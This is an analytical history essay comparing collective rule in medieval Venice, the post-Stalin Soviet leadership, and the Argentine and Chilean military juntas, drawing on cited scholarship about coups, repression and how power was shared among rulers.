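Marino Faliero came from one of Venice's oldest noble families and was about 80 when he became doge in September 1354. That November the Genoese captured a Venetian fleet at Porto Longo in Greece, and many commoners blamed the nobles. Faliero plotted with Bertuccio Isarello, a seaman, and Filippo Calendario, a stonemason, to overthrow the nobles' government and make himself prince. His motives are unclear. In a popular story he was avenging an insult to his young wife, but modern historians often reject it.

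The conspirators planned to strike in mid-April 1355, but some of them warned nobles they knew. The councillors and the Ten met without the doge and called in twenty other nobles to help judge him. They executed Isarello and Calendario on 16 April and beheaded Faliero the next day.

The nobles could hardly have acted so quickly if the doge alone had been able to summon them. Faliero also had no army of his own, whereas Caesar and Hemedti commanded troops personally loyal to them. Faliero had to recruit commoners, and each recruit made a leak more likely. But the nobles were also lucky, as they had been before. In 1300 someone overheard a plot by a commoner named Boccono to force his way into the Great Council and make it readmit excluded families. In 1310 a defector gave away Tiepolo's revolt the night before, and a storm then kept the rebel groups from coordinating their attack.

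### What the checks did for everyone else

Even with limits on the doge, the nobles used their power against outsiders. Before the closure, even a merchant with no money could trade overseas through a contract called a colleganza. An investor at home typically put up all the capital and took three-quarters of the profit, and the merchant who made the voyage took the rest. In 1324 the republic barred merchants from shipping goods worth more than their assessed wealth, which kept out the poor. In the same decade it took over the convoys of galleys that carried silk, spices and other valuable cargo, and let only nobles bid to operate them.

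Puga and Trefler examined 381 surviving contracts. Commoners took part in 51 percent of those from 1241–1261, 27 percent of those from 1310–1323, and only one of the 34 from 1324–1342. One notary seems to have drawn up all 34, so the fairest comparison is with his own earlier contracts, where commoners took part in 7 of 44. This comparison also shows a decline, though it is smaller and based on few cases. Commoners continued to trade in bulk goods on less profitable routes.

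The galley trade later became concentrated in fewer hands, even within the nobility. Between 1495 and 1529, just 30 men from 17 families held 38 percent of the shares in the galleys. Puga and Trefler see the closure as the beginning of the end of Venice's maritime economy. But Ottoman expansion and new Atlantic routes also hurt Venetian shipping, and the city was still a major manufacturer of woollen cloth in the mid-1500s.

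Poorer nobles, unlike commoners, had votes they could use to protect themselves. Many lost their money in the decades after the plague of 1348. In 1367, the Great Council passed a law that gave it a say over every candidate for a government job. The law passed on the fifth vote, against strong opposition from the richest families. Later laws reserved some of these jobs for poor nobles.

Venice's subjects elsewhere had even less say. By the fifteenth century the republic ruled Padua, Verona and other mainland cities, as well as Crete and other territories overseas, and the leading families of these places had no seats in the Great Council. *How a Colony Should Be Governed* explains that each governor carried a document containing his oath and instructions, which limited what he could do. Venice set these limits, and it also set the taxes. In 1363 even Venetian settlers on Crete rebelled over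 a new tax, and the republic sent an army to crush them. When Venice lost a major battle at Agnadello in 1509, nobles in several mainland cities welcomed the invaders, but many peasants stayed loyal, apparently because they disliked their local nobles more than they disliked Venice.

Venice offers an unusually direct test of whether checks among rulers help the people they rule, because the doge's powers were tightly limited both before and after the closure of the Great Council. Commoners took part in about half the surviving trade contracts in the mid-thirteenth century but had almost disappeared from them by the 1330s. The doge had not grown stronger in the meantime, but a commoner who got rich could no longer expect to join the council. The checks probably did protect ordinary Venetians from a doge who could seize their goods and from the kind of civil strife that troubled Genoa, protections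 the nobles also wanted for themselves. But limits on the doge did not stop the nobles from shutting other people out when they stood to gain from it, as they did in the galley trade.

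## The removal of Khrushchev and Soviet collective leadership

When Stalin died on 5 March 1953, his colleagues had at least as much reason as Venice's nobles to restrain their next leader. Stalin had killed many of their friends and was apparently planning to get rid of some of them too. They divided the main posts among the members of a small party committee, known as the Presidium from 1952 to 1966 and as the Politburo before and after, but they had no fixed terms, rotating offices or inquisitors.

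After Stalin died in March 1953, Georgy Malenkov became premier, a post that both Lenin and Stalin had held. Lavrenti Beria took the interior ministry, which now included the political police. Vyacheslav Molotov got the foreign ministry and Nikolai Bulganin the defence ministry. Nikita Khrushchev ran the party's central office and became its First Secretary in September. Torigian (2022), in *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, quotes a Russian historian who thought Khrushchev's formal position gave him the worst odds of all. Yet by 1958 he was both party leader and premier. His colleagues forced him to retire in 1964.

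### Beria and Malenkov

In the spring of 1953 Beria did more than anyone else to undo Stalin's policies. He banned torture, reopened the case of the doctors whom Stalin had accused of plotting murder, and proposed letting people choose more freely where to live. He also told the Presidium that the authorities had arrested, killed or exiled 270,000 Lithuanians, a tenth of the population, between 1944 and 1952. His colleagues agreed with most of his proposals, but they feared his police, who might be listening to their conversations and held files on what each of them had done under Stalin.

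On 26 June, Khrushchev and Malenkov had a group of army officers wait near the room where the Presidium was meeting. At a signal from Malenkov, the officers came in and arrested Beria. One of them, the war hero Marshal Georgy Zhukov, thought some people in the room suspected a military coup. The army hid Beria in a bunker and brought tank divisions into Moscow. Under party rules, Beria had the right to answer the charges before the Central Committee, the larger body that formally chose the Presidium, but his colleagues never let him. A special court headed by another marshal sentenced him to death in December.

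Acemoglu and his co-authors saw Beria's fall as a case of weaker members combining against the strongest. Torigian's account supports this, but it also shows that the weaker members needed the army as well as each other's agreement, because Beria's own men guarded the Kremlin.

In 1954 the leadership put the political police under a new committee, the KGB, which was supposed to answer to the party. Its first chairman, Ivan Serov, had worked with Khrushchev in Ukraine and stayed loyal to him.

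Malenkov was the next to be demoted. He was popular and, by most accounts, the most conciliatory of the leaders. In August 1953 he promised more consumer goods and lower taxes on farming, and peasants began calling an overfull glass of moonshine a "malenkovskii". His colleagues accused him of seeking cheap popularity and brought up his old friendship with Beria. In February 1955 Bulganin replaced him as premier, and Zhukov took over the defence ministry. Molotov had helped Khrushchev against Malenkov, as Zinoviev and Kamenev had helped Stalin against Trotsky, and like them he came to regret it. Khrushchev had the Central Committee criticize Molotov that July, took the foreign ministry from him in 1956, and in May 1957 attacked him before an audience of writers, many of whom were not even party members.

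### June 1957

By June 1957, seven of the Presidium's eleven full members wanted to remove Khrushchev as First Secretary. The main planners were Molotov, Malenkov, Bulganin and Lazar Kaganovich, another of Stalin's old lieutenants. They accused Khrushchev of making rushed decisions on his own and of building a cult around himself, and they wanted Presidium members to take turns chairing its meetings.

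*'She Saved Him'* (Brown, 2025) reconstructs what happened from the unedited record of the Central Committee meeting that followed. On 18 June the plotters called a Presidium meeting at short notice, supposedly to discuss speeches for Leningrad's 250th anniversary. Some of Khrushchev's supporters were away, and Bulganin had sent Zhukov to a training exercise 65 kilometres from Moscow. This left only Khrushchev and Anastas Mikoyan, the trade specialist, against six opponents.

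Ekaterina Furtseva, who ran the party in Moscow and was the only woman in the leadership, realized that something was wrong and said they must get Zhukov. Either she or Leonid Brezhnev, then a junior member, telephoned him, and he raced back by car at 120 kilometres an hour. The meeting ended without a decision, partly because the leaders were due at a reception that evening.

The plotters had most of the votes in the Presidium, but the army and the KGB backed Khrushchev. Zhukov told the Presidium that the army would not support removing the leadership, and Serov refused to hand over the KGB. Military planes brought Central Committee members to Moscow from all over the country. On the fourth day about twenty of them, including Serov and another marshal, got into the Presidium's meeting and demanded that the full Central Committee decide. Maksim Saburov, one of the plotters, said that officers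 had come this time and tanks would come next.

The Central Committee met for eight days. Zhukov opened the attack with documents that he said showed Molotov and Kaganovich approving the execution of 38,679 people under Stalin. Kaganovich asked whether Khrushchev had not signed similar papers in Ukraine. According to one former police official, Serov had supplied the documents and destroyed those that incriminated Khrushchev. The committee condemned Khrushchev's opponents as an "anti-party group" and expelled Molotov, Malenkov and Kaganovich from its ranks. Molotov became ambassador to Mongolia, and Malenkov went to run a power station in Kazakhstan.

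Torigian thinks the outcome was settled before the Central Committee met. Brown thinks it was still in doubt, and notes that 11 of the 14 people Khrushchev later promoted spoke near the end, perhaps because he didn't want to reveal his new team too early. That evidence is fairly indirect, and the transcript shows members shouting down the accused almost from the start, which makes it hard to believe that many were undecided. They may have been a few days earlier, when nobody knew who would win.

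### October 1964

Khrushchev dismissed Zhukov four months after Zhukov had saved him. In March 1958 he became premier as well as party leader. Only four members of the 1957 Presidium remained in 1964, according to Wesson's 1972 article *The USSR*. Khrushchev also treated his colleagues rudely. At a meeting in August 1964, he told Aleksandr Shelepin, who ran the State Control Commission, to stick a memorandum in the nose of Dmitry Polyansky, a deputy premier, and Polyansky protested that he was a human being.

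Khrushchev then said that he would bring younger people into the Presidium after his holiday, and Torigian thinks this finally persuaded Khrushchev's colleagues to act. Brezhnev, by now his deputy in the party, and Nikolai Podgorny, another party secretary, did much of the planning. Vladimir Semichastny, the head of the KGB, and Shelepin, his predecessor, supported them. The defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, agreed to keep the army out of it.

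The plotters were still terrified. When the Ukrainian party leader, Petro Shelest, suggested that they meet to discuss the problem, Brezhnev replied that whoever spoke first would be thrown out first. When Brezhnev heard that Khrushchev might have found out about the plot, he wept and said that Khrushchev would shoot them all.

On 12 October his colleagues called Khrushchev back from the Black Sea. Semichastny had already replaced Khrushchev's guards. Over the next two days the Presidium accused him of rudeness, of making decisions alone, of failures in agriculture and of repeated reorganizations, including one that had split the party into industrial and farming branches. Some members also brought up the risk he had taken by putting missiles in Cuba. Only Mikoyan suggested letting him keep one of his posts. Khrushchev gave in, and he reportedly told Mikoyan that nobody could have dreamed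 of telling Stalin to retire. The Central Committee approved his removal on 14 October without a debate, and the newspapers blamed his age and health. He kept a pension and a house outside Moscow.

The plotters of 1957 and 1964 both had a majority in the Presidium, but those of 1964 also had the support of the KGB, the army's consent and the backing of enough Central Committee members, whom they had been sounding out for months. They remembered 1957, and when one speaker went on too long, Aleksei Kosygin, soon to be premier, warned that the Central Committee might come and carry them all out.

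### Rules, reputations and force

One possible explanation for both results is that the party's institutions worked. The Central Committee was formally superior to the Presidium, so in 1957 it overruled a lower body, and in 1964 it accepted that body's advice. Charles Bohlen, until recently the American ambassador in Moscow, concluded in 1957 that collective leadership was real and that nobody had used or threatened force.

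Torigian thinks Bohlen was almost completely wrong. By his definition, an institution needs clear rules and an impartial third party to enforce them, and the Soviet leadership had neither. So the contests depended on personal prestige, compromising material, who could choose the body that made the decision, and whom the army and police would obey. The Central Committee had never before overturned a majority of the Presidium. Serov writes in his memoirs that he said he would not give up the KGB unless the Central Committee decided it, and that even Khrushchev replied that the Presidium had the right to take it from him.

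Torigian also argues that policy mattered much less than historians used to think. Molotov chaired the commission that reviewed the most sensitive cases of people convicted under Stalin, and he was in some ways readier than Khrushchev to compromise with the West over Germany, although he is usually described as a hardliner who wanted to stop Khrushchev's reforms. Khrushchev, who had denounced Stalin in 1956, was publicly praising him in January 1957. The plotters of 1957 disagreed about many things, but they all objected to the way Khrushchev treated them.

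This account is persuasive about Beria and mostly persuasive about 1957. But if prestige and control of the army decided everything, Zhukov, the defence minister and the country's most famous soldier, should have been very hard to remove. He fell without a fight in October 1957 because the civilian leaders were united against him. Prestige also explains little about 1964, when Khrushchev, the most famous man in the country, lost to Brezhnev, who was little known outside the party.

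The rules had some effect even in 1957. By one account, Zhukov offered to arrest the plotters, and Mikhail Suslov, another Presidium member, asked what crime they could be accused of. Khrushchev instead had them outvoted in the Central Committee. He had spent years winning over regional party leaders, who made up a large part of that body, by giving them more control over budgets and appointments. If the Central Committee had been hostile, he would probably have needed to use force openly, and it is far from clear that the army would have agreed. The rules were loose enough to let the side with the army and the KGB choose which body would decide, but that side still wanted a vote it could win.

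### Brezhnev outgrows his colleagues

In October 1964 the Central Committee also decided that nobody should again be both party leader and premier. Brezhnev became First Secretary and Kosygin became premier, while Podgorny became head of state the following year. The new leaders soon reunited the two branches of the party, and in 1966 they dropped Khrushchev's rule that party committees replace some of their members at each election. The political scientist T. H. Rigby, whom Wesson cites, believed they had also agreed to limit patronage and balance the seats on the main committees.

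Brezhnev kept to the 1964 decision that the party leader could not also be premier, but he still became much more powerful than his colleagues. He moved Shelepin from the party Secretariat to the trade unions, and over the following decade he sidelined or removed Shelest, Polyansky, Podgorny and several others. In 1977 he took Podgorny's job as head of state, a post the 1964 decision did not cover. He also received medals, a marshal's rank and a literary prize for his memoirs.

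Brezhnev never became as powerful as Stalin. Gill (2019), in *Dictators and Leadership*, distinguishes between predominant dictators, who are clearly the strongest member of the leadership but generally work through it, and dominant ones, who can override all their colleagues combined whenever they like. Stalin was dominant from the mid-1930s, while Brezhnev was only predominant even at his height in the 1970s. Khrushchev often behaved like a dominant leader after 1957, but his colleagues were stronger than he was once they acted together.

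Gill also notes that members of such leaderships usually run a ministry, an army or a police force, which gives them expertise and followers of their own. This became important as Brezhnev's health failed from the mid-1970s and power passed mainly to Yuri Andropov at the KGB, Dmitry Ustinov at the defence ministry and Andrei Gromyko at the foreign ministry. According to Torigian, if these three agreed and Brezhnev approved, nobody else in the Politburo dared to object.

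### How the Soviet Union changed after Stalin

The greatest change after Stalin was the end of mass terror. The political police recorded about 680,000 executions in 1937 and 1938 alone, and the camps and labour colonies held roughly 2.5 million people when Stalin died. Between 1957 and 1985 the courts convicted about 8,000 people of anti-Soviet agitation or slander. The state still sent dissidents to psychiatric hospitals, and in 1962 its troops killed more than twenty people during a strike in Novocherkassk.

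Collective leadership partly explains the end of mass terror. The releases of prisoners began within weeks of Stalin's death, when no single person was in charge, and several of the men who approved them had signed death lists. Torigian notes that official reviews of Stalin's victims slowed down after Khrushchev beat his rivals in 1957. But mass terror did not return while Khrushchev dominated the leadership, so collective leadership cannot be the whole explanation. Every senior official had lived in fear of the police under Stalin, and none wanted to go through that again, whoever was in charge.

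Officials also became much safer in their jobs, though this took longer. Between 1953 and early 1956, Khrushchev replaced 45 of the 84 most important regional party leaders. About half of the Central Committee's full members kept their seats in 1961, and about four-fifths did in 1966. Policy became steadier too, as Brezhnev and Kosygin abandoned many of Khrushchev's sudden campaigns.

Because officials were so secure in their posts, the leadership grew old, and by the early 1980s the average member of the Politburo was about 70. Kosygin tried in 1965 to give factory managers more freedom, but the ministries gradually took it back, and no one at the top was willing to stop them. By Western estimates, economic growth fell from between 5 and 6 percent a year in the 1950s to around 2 percent in the early 1980s. Some of this slowdown would have happened under any leadership, because the country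 was running out of spare workers and cheap raw materials, but a leadership that almost never dismissed anyone was badly placed to respond to it.

### The decision to invade Afghanistan

Two Soviet decisions are evidence against the common argument that committees are cautious because each member can point out risks the others have missed. The Presidium approved sending missiles to Cuba, although the idea was Khrushchev's own. The decision to invade Afghanistan in December 1979 is stronger evidence, because it came from a group whose nominal leader was too ill to impose much on anyone.

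In March 1979 Afghanistan's communist government asked for Soviet troops to help put down a rebellion. The Politburo discussed the request over several days and refused. Andropov, Gromyko and Kosygin all warned that Soviet soldiers would end up fighting the Afghan people. That autumn Hafizullah Amin overthrew the Afghan leader, Nur Muhammad Taraki, and had him killed. Andropov and Ustinov came to believe that Amin might turn to the United States, and persuaded Gromyko and Brezhnev. On 12 December a small group of Politburo members approved the invasion in a short handwritten note that avoided naming the country. Kosygin, the most consistent opponent, was absent. Other members signed it later. The chief of the general staff, Nikolai Ogarkov, had objected, but Andropov told him to stick to military matters.

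The war lasted nine years. It killed about 15,000 Soviet soldiers and probably more than half a million Afghans.

The recklessness of December can be blamed partly on the few men who bypassed the committee, which had been cautious when it debated the question in March. But those men included the heads of the army, the KGB and the foreign ministry, who knew more about Afghanistan than anyone else in the leadership and had argued against invading nine months earlier. Sharing the decision did not make them check one another's fears about Amin. It may even have made things worse, because each could rely on the others' judgement, and colleagues outside the group had learned not to interfere. The speed of the decision impressed Deng Xiaoping, then China's leader, who, Torigian reports, thought the Soviet system superior to America's because a Politburo meeting was enough to launch an invasion.

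### Wesson's five to seven years

Wesson observed in 1972 that after Lenin, Stalin and Khrushchev, collective rule had each time lasted five to seven years before one man became dominant. He expected the Soviet system to keep alternating between collective and one-man rule. A committee with no legal division of powers could not stop one member from promoting his friends, and it was bad at replacing its own members. Between July 1953 and June 1957, for example, the Presidium lost nobody and added only two people. Someone would eventually have to decide on replacements. But a single leader had no legal basis for his power either, and his colleagues would grow tired of him.

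The dates fit only roughly. Five to seven years is about right for the period after Lenin. After Stalin, collective rule lasted a little over four years if it ended in June 1957, or five if it ended when Khrushchev became premier. After Khrushchev, Wesson dated Brezhnev's pre-eminence from the celebrations of Lenin's centenary in April 1970, five and a half years after the coup. But he admitted that Brezhnev was still more the Politburo's leader than its boss, and this remained largely true until Brezhnev died in November 1982. If collective leadership means that no member can decide major matters alone, it probably lasted the full 18 years from the coup to his death.

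Wesson's other forecasts were more accurate. He expected each new Soviet dictator to be weaker than the last, and thought a future one might be little more than a trustee for the elite, which is a fair description of Brezhnev in his final years. He also suggested that collective leadership, if it survived, might come to resemble the closed ruling class of Venice. The Politburo did become closed and elderly, but unlike the Venetians it had no regular way of replacing its leaders. Brezhnev's successor, Andropov, died after 15 months in office, and Andropov's successor, Konstantin Chernenko, died after 13.

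In March 1985 the Politburo chose Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54, as general secretary, and within a year he pushed out three of its senior members. This was close to what Wesson had predicted, since the need for new people gave one man the chance to gather power. But Wesson had assumed that the system would survive each swing between collective and one-man rule. Gorbachev used his power to introduce contested elections, and by the end of 1990 the Politburo no longer governed the country.

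## The military juntas of Argentina and Chile

Soviet leaders who wanted to remove a colleague had to find out which side the army and the political police would take. In a military junta, each member commands his own armed force, so he should find it easier to enforce a veto. Argentina's junta of 1976 to 1983 and Chile's of 1973 to 1990 are useful for testing this because they seized power in neighbouring countries within three years of each other, and both claimed to be at war with Marxist subversion. But Argentina's commanders kept power divided among the services, whereas in Chile one general took most of it.

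### How Argentina's commanders divided the state

On 24 March 1976 Jorge Videla of the army, Emilio Massera of the navy and Orlando Agosti of the air force overthrew President Isabel Perón. After the 1966 coup, the commanders at the time had given almost all their power to one general, Juan Carlos Onganía, and the navy in particular did not want the army to dominate again. *Construyendo instituciones autoritarias*, García Holgado's comparison of the two dictatorships, describes the rules the 1976 commanders chose instead. The junta stood above the president. Its members could serve for up to three years, and each service picked its own commander. Formally, two of the three members could settle most questions, but in practice all three had to agree. They also needed a unanimous vote to appoint or dismiss a president, who had to be a retired officer from outside the junta.

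The services then divided the government by what they called the 33 percent rule. Each got two of the eight ministries, and civilians got the other two. They also shared out provinces, state companies, trade unions and broadcasters. The army got more than a third, with half the provincial governorships and the ministries of the interior and labour. Inside each ministry, the other two services placed officers to watch the service in charge. At the foreign ministry, the navy ran policy, the army ran personnel and the air force handled trade talks. Officials answered first to their own commander and then to the president.

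These rules made it hard for anyone to take over, but also hard to govern. The economy minister, José Martínez de Hoz, announced a large programme of privatization within days of the coup. Officers ran most of the companies he wanted to sell, and they blocked him. García Holgado argues that they did so only partly out of nationalism. Each service measured its power by how much of the state it controlled, so giving up a company meant losing power relative to the other two.

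The commanders broke their own rule about the presidency almost immediately, when Videla became president but kept command of the army and his seat on the junta. Massera fought this arrangement until 1978, when Roberto Viola took over the army and Videla retired from it but stayed on as president. Viola succeeded Videla as president in March 1981. That December a new junta dismissed Viola, and one of its members, the army commander Leopoldo Galtieri, became president while keeping his command. Galtieri was president for six months. The regime's fourth and last president, Reynaldo Bignone, handed power to an elected civilian in December 1983.

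### Who chose the victims

The military had a plan for repression before it took power. In October 1975 Perón's government let the armed forces operate against left-wing guerrillas throughout the country. The journalist Guy Gugliotta describes Directive 404/75, which divided Argentina into defence zones matching the army's corps. After the coup, the generals who commanded these zones became so powerful that Argentines called them warlords. The navy ran its own secret prison at its Mechanics School in Buenos Aires, and the air force had a few smaller ones.

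In 1985 a civilian court tried nine former Argentine commanders. Equipo Nizkor's *De la participación* (1985), a published part of the judgment, describes the method the court found they had ordered. Units seized suspects named in intelligence reports, usually at night, held them blindfolded in secret and tortured them for more names. The commanders left lower-ranking officers wide freedom to decide whether to free prisoners, send them to court or kill them. The security forces denied holding any of these people, who became known as the disappeared. Navy crews drugged many of them and threw them from aircraft into the sea.

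The best-known count of the disappeared comes from CONADEP, a commission that the new civilian government set up in December 1983. It listed 8,960 people who were still missing, using statements from relatives and survivors and the files of human rights groups. The commission called the list incomplete because some families were too frightened to come forward and others had no surviving members. The list also left out people whose relatives had recovered their bodies. A government register published in 2015 has about 8,600 names, but it covers known killings as well as disappearances and includes some victims from before the coup.

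Human rights groups usually give a figure of 30,000 victims in Argentina. *The Grim Reaper* (Alemán, 2021), a cross-national study of political killing, cites a range of 20,000 to 30,000. No list of names supports totals this high, which rest on assumptions about how many cases went unreported. The best evidence for a high figure is a July 1978 report by a Chilean agent in Buenos Aires that Argentine army intelligence, itself involved in the killings, had counted 22,000 dead and disappeared since 1975. If that figure is right, most of the victims are missing from the lists, but nobody has found the count itself. Bignone's government ordered the destruction of many records in 1983, so the true number may never be known.

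### Did rivalry make the killing worse?

Several features of the junta could have made it more violent. García Holgado notes that the units running the killing gained power over the rest of the regime, which gave ambitious generals a reason to kill more people. Commanders also needed their subordinates' support and were reluctant to discipline them. Each service controlled its own prisons, so none could easily stop the others. Rivalry sometimes led to the killing of the regime's own people. In December 1978 kidnappers, probably from the navy, murdered Elena Holmberg, a diplomat who reportedly knew about Massera's secret political dealings in Paris.

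Two studies of army officers provide evidence on part of this argument. In *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations*, Scharpf and Gläßel collected the records of 4,287 Argentine officers, 152 of whom served in Intelligence Battalion 601, the army's secret police. The army forced out officers whom it repeatedly passed over for promotion, and those with poor academy results were most at risk. Joining the battalion gave them another way to advance. An average infantry officer had about a 2.5 percent chance of serving in it if he came from the top of his class, and about a 9 percent chance if he came from the bottom. Academy results still explain only a small part of who joined.

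This is good evidence that ambition made officers willing to torture for the junta, but they were competing within a single service. A personal dictator could use such competition just as well, and Scharpf and Gläßel find hints of the same pattern in Hitler's Gestapo. They also describe Battalion 601 as a coordinating body that collected intelligence from all the other agencies and reported to both the junta and the army command. Local officers often decided who lived, but many of them worked from shared files, so the repression was less fragmented than the map of zones suggests.

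The other study, Scharpf's *Ideology and state terror* (2018), points to an advantage of leaving decisions to local officers. It compared commanders from different branches of the army. Those from the infantry, artillery and communications tended to be nationalists who shared the junta's aims, and they committed significantly more violence than the more liberal cavalry officers, who rejected the terror. All served under the same leaders, and the cavalry officers would presumably have killed more people if they had followed the junta's wishes as closely as the others did.

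The larger problem for the rivalry argument is that the commanders agreed about the killing. Their vetoes stopped privatizations because some of them objected, but they had no such dispute over the killing, and they worked together to cover it up. In 2013 Argentine officials found 280 sets of the junta's secret minutes in a basement at air force headquarters. According to *Actas Tomo 3*, a published volume of these minutes, the commanders discussed how to "perfect" a joint document on the disappeared.

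Divided power probably mattered more once some leaders wanted to reduce the repression. In September 1979 the junta released the newspaper publisher Jacobo Timerman, whom the security forces had tortured. General Luciano Benjamín Menéndez, who commanded the zone around Córdoba, rebelled and demanded Viola's resignation. The revolt failed within days, but any leader thinking of restraining the regional commanders knew that they had troops and might use them. A veto was also of little help, because it could block only proposals that needed everyone's approval, and local units needed no new approval to go on killing.

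The trial shows how divided command later helped some of the commanders. The prosecutors wanted to hold each junta jointly responsible, but the judges held each man responsible for his own service. According to the Comisión por la Memoria's *guia para docentes juicio a las juntas*, this decision explains the air force's light sentences. Equipo Nizkor's *Graduación e individualización de la pena* (1985) reports that the court convicted Videla of 66 murders and Massera of three, and sentenced both to life imprisonment. It convicted Agosti of eight counts of torture and three of robbery, and sentenced him to four and a half years. These figures cover only the cases the court examined, but they suggest that the air force killed far fewer people. Agosti nevertheless had a veto at the top of the same government and did not use it to stop the other two.

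### The decision to invade the Falklands

Argentina had claimed the Falkland Islands, a British colony in the South Atlantic, since the nineteenth century. In December 1981 the navy's commander, Jorge Anaya, backed Galtieri's bid for the presidency. By most accounts, Galtieri promised in return to support Anaya's wish to take the islands. If so, each man agreed to what the other wanted in exchange for his support, much as Rome's triumvirs had when drawing up their lists of victims.

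In January 1982 Argentina's junta ordered a small group of officers to secretly plan a landing on the Falkland Islands. The junta intended to seize the islands with little bloodshed, leave a small garrison and negotiate from a stronger position. The plan would not be ready before May, and waiting longer had advantages because the navy had received only five of the fourteen French strike aircraft it had ordered, and the southern winter would make it harder for Britain to respond.

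On 19 March Argentine scrap-metal workers raised their country's flag on South Georgia, another British island, and Britain sent a ship with marines to remove them. The junta feared that Britain would now reinforce the Falklands. On 26 March it decided to invade at once, and troops landed on 2 April. Galtieri and his colleagues wrongly believed that Britain would not fight for such remote islands and that the United States would stay neutral. As with the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, secrecy kept many people who might have challenged these assumptions out of the discussions.

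The junta then found it very hard to back down. Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state, flew between London and Buenos Aires in April to seek a compromise. He later complained that Galtieri could not commit to anything, because the other services and even the army's corps commanders had to agree. His complaint fits García Holgado's account, in which senior officers below the junta gained more and more say over its decisions. But crowds in Buenos Aires had cheered the invasion, so a lone dictator might also have been afraid to withdraw.

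Argentina surrendered on 14 June. The war had killed 649 Argentines, 255 British servicemen and three islanders. The army's generals forced Galtieri out within days and chose Bignone as president by themselves. The navy and air force left the junta in protest and did not return until September.

The invasion of the Falklands was a clear failure of collective leadership, since any of the three commanders could have prevented it. But a single ruler might not have done better. Galtieri was president, army commander and junta member, and he wanted a popular success for himself. Collective rule probably contributed to the invasion by letting Anaya demand the islands in return for his support.

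### How Pinochet outgrew Chile's junta

On 11 September 1973 Chile's armed forces overthrew the elected socialist president, Salvador Allende. The new junta had four members: Augusto Pinochet of the army, José Toribio Merino of the navy, Gustavo Leigh of the air force and César Mendoza of the Carabineros, the national police. Merino and Leigh had organized much of the coup, while Pinochet joined only a few days beforehand. The four initially talked of taking turns as president. Pinochet went first because the army was the oldest service, and he never handed the presidency to another member.

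In June 1974 a decree gave Pinochet executive power as Supreme Head of the Nation, and in December he took the title of president. The other commanders kept their seats on the junta, which now acted mainly as a legislature.

Pinochet also kept direct command of the army. Geddes and colleagues note that officers in collegial regimes often make their leader retire from active duty so that he cannot control their careers. Argentina's commanders had written such a rule, though they did not always follow it. Pinochet decided the promotions and retirements of Chilean army officers for 16 years, and within a few years the senior generals owed him their positions.

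The secret police gave Pinochet a third source of power. In the first weeks after the coup, some regional commanders killed many prisoners, while others treated them lawfully. In October 1973 Pinochet sent General Sergio Arellano around the country by helicopter to impose a harder line, and Arellano's men took dozens of prisoners out of local jails and killed them. Some officers resisted. Geddes and colleagues, drawing on work by Pablo Policzer, explain that the junta set up a central security service partly because it could not control local commanders, and partly because the commanders' disagreements threatened to split the army.

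This service, the DINA, formally answered to the junta, but in practice its head, Colonel Manuel Contreras, reported to Pinochet. It tortured and killed left-wing opponents and helped Pinochet keep watch on the armed forces. In 1974 it murdered Carlos Prats, Pinochet's predecessor as army commander, in Buenos Aires. In 1976 its agents killed Orlando Letelier, a former minister under Allende, with a car bomb in Washington. American pressure over that attack helped persuade Pinochet to replace the DINA with another agency in 1977.

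Leigh was the only commander who openly opposed Pinochet for long. In July 1978 he told an Italian newspaper that Chile needed a timetable for returning to civilian rule. Pinochet, Merino and Mendoza declared Leigh unfit for office, and soldiers surrounded air force bases. Nearly all the air force's generals left with him. His replacement, Fernando Matthei, had been well down the seniority list.

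### What the other commanders could still block

Barros argues in *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship* that most scholars are wrong to treat Pinochet as a model of one-man rule. He shared their view when he began his research, but changed his mind as he read the regime's papers, including word-for-word transcripts of the junta's meetings that a retired officer lent him.

Barros found that the rules of 1974 and 1975 required the junta to pass laws unanimously, so each commander could stop any law that Pinochet wanted. When Pinochet later tried to take over lawmaking as well, the navy and air force blocked him. Barros sees the constitution of 1980 as the compromise that ended this dispute. After it took effect in March 1981, Pinochet remained president, but another army general took his seat on the junta and a constitutional court could overrule the commanders. In an earlier article, *Personalization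 and Institutional Constraints* (2001), Barros concluded more broadly that collective rule can also be stable. García Holgado contrasts Chile, whose rulers agreed on a constitution and put it into effect, with Argentina, whose armed services drew up competing political plans and carried out none of them.

The transcripts are strong evidence about lawmaking, where each decree required every commander's signature. But Pinochet did not need new laws to run the army or the DINA, and the DINA could abduct people without those signatures. Barros himself writes that before the constitution, nothing limited the junta when its members agreed, and that the courts failed to protect people from the repression. It therefore seems best to describe Chile's government as largely personal rule over the executive, the army and the secret police, combined with collective control over the law.

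### The night of the 1988 plebiscite

At the end of Pinochet's first term, the constitution required a plebiscite in which voters would accept or reject the commanders' candidate for the next eight years. In 1985 the constitutional court ruled that an independent electoral tribunal had to supervise the vote. The opposition could therefore send observers to polling stations and make its own count. In August 1988 the commanders nominated Pinochet, although some of them would have preferred a civilian.

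Chileans voted on 5 October. That evening the government announced early results showing Pinochet ahead, then published almost nothing for hours. The opposition's count showed him losing. At about one in the morning Matthei arrived at the presidential palace for a meeting of the commanders and told reporters that the "No" side seemed to have won.

Matthei later said that Pinochet then asked the commanders to sign a document giving him emergency powers, and that he tore it up. Merino and Rodolfo Stange, who now led the Carabineros, also refused. Matthei had an obvious interest in telling the story this way, but American intelligence reports also describe Pinochet as furious and looking for a way to overturn the result. The government conceded shortly afterwards. The final count was about 56 percent to 44 against Pinochet, and an elected president, Patricio Aylwin, took office in March 1990.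 Pinochet stayed on as army commander until 1998.

Barros credits the constitution with stopping the regime from deciding the outcome by itself. The commanders' separate forces probably also mattered, because Pinochet could not easily threaten all three of them at once. Each explanation depends partly on the other, because the commanders might have accepted a false result if there had been no independent count, and Pinochet might have ignored the count if the commanders had not refused to go along with him.

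### Deaths per million people

Argentina had about 26 million people in 1976, and Chile had about 10 million in 1973. Chile's official commissions, working after 1990, identified about 3,200 people whom political violence had killed or who had disappeared. A small number of these were soldiers and police, or other victims whom the state had not killed. Dividing each count by the population gives very different pictures of Argentina:

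| Count | Victims | Per million people |
|---|---|---|
| Chile: official count of killed and disappeared | 3,200 | 320 |
| Argentina: 2015 register of killed and disappeared | 8,600 | 330 |
| Argentina: CONADEP, disappeared only | 8,960 | 345 |
| Argentina: reported army count, 1975 to mid-1978 | 22,000 | 850 |
| Argentina: human rights groups' estimate | 30,000 | 1,150 |

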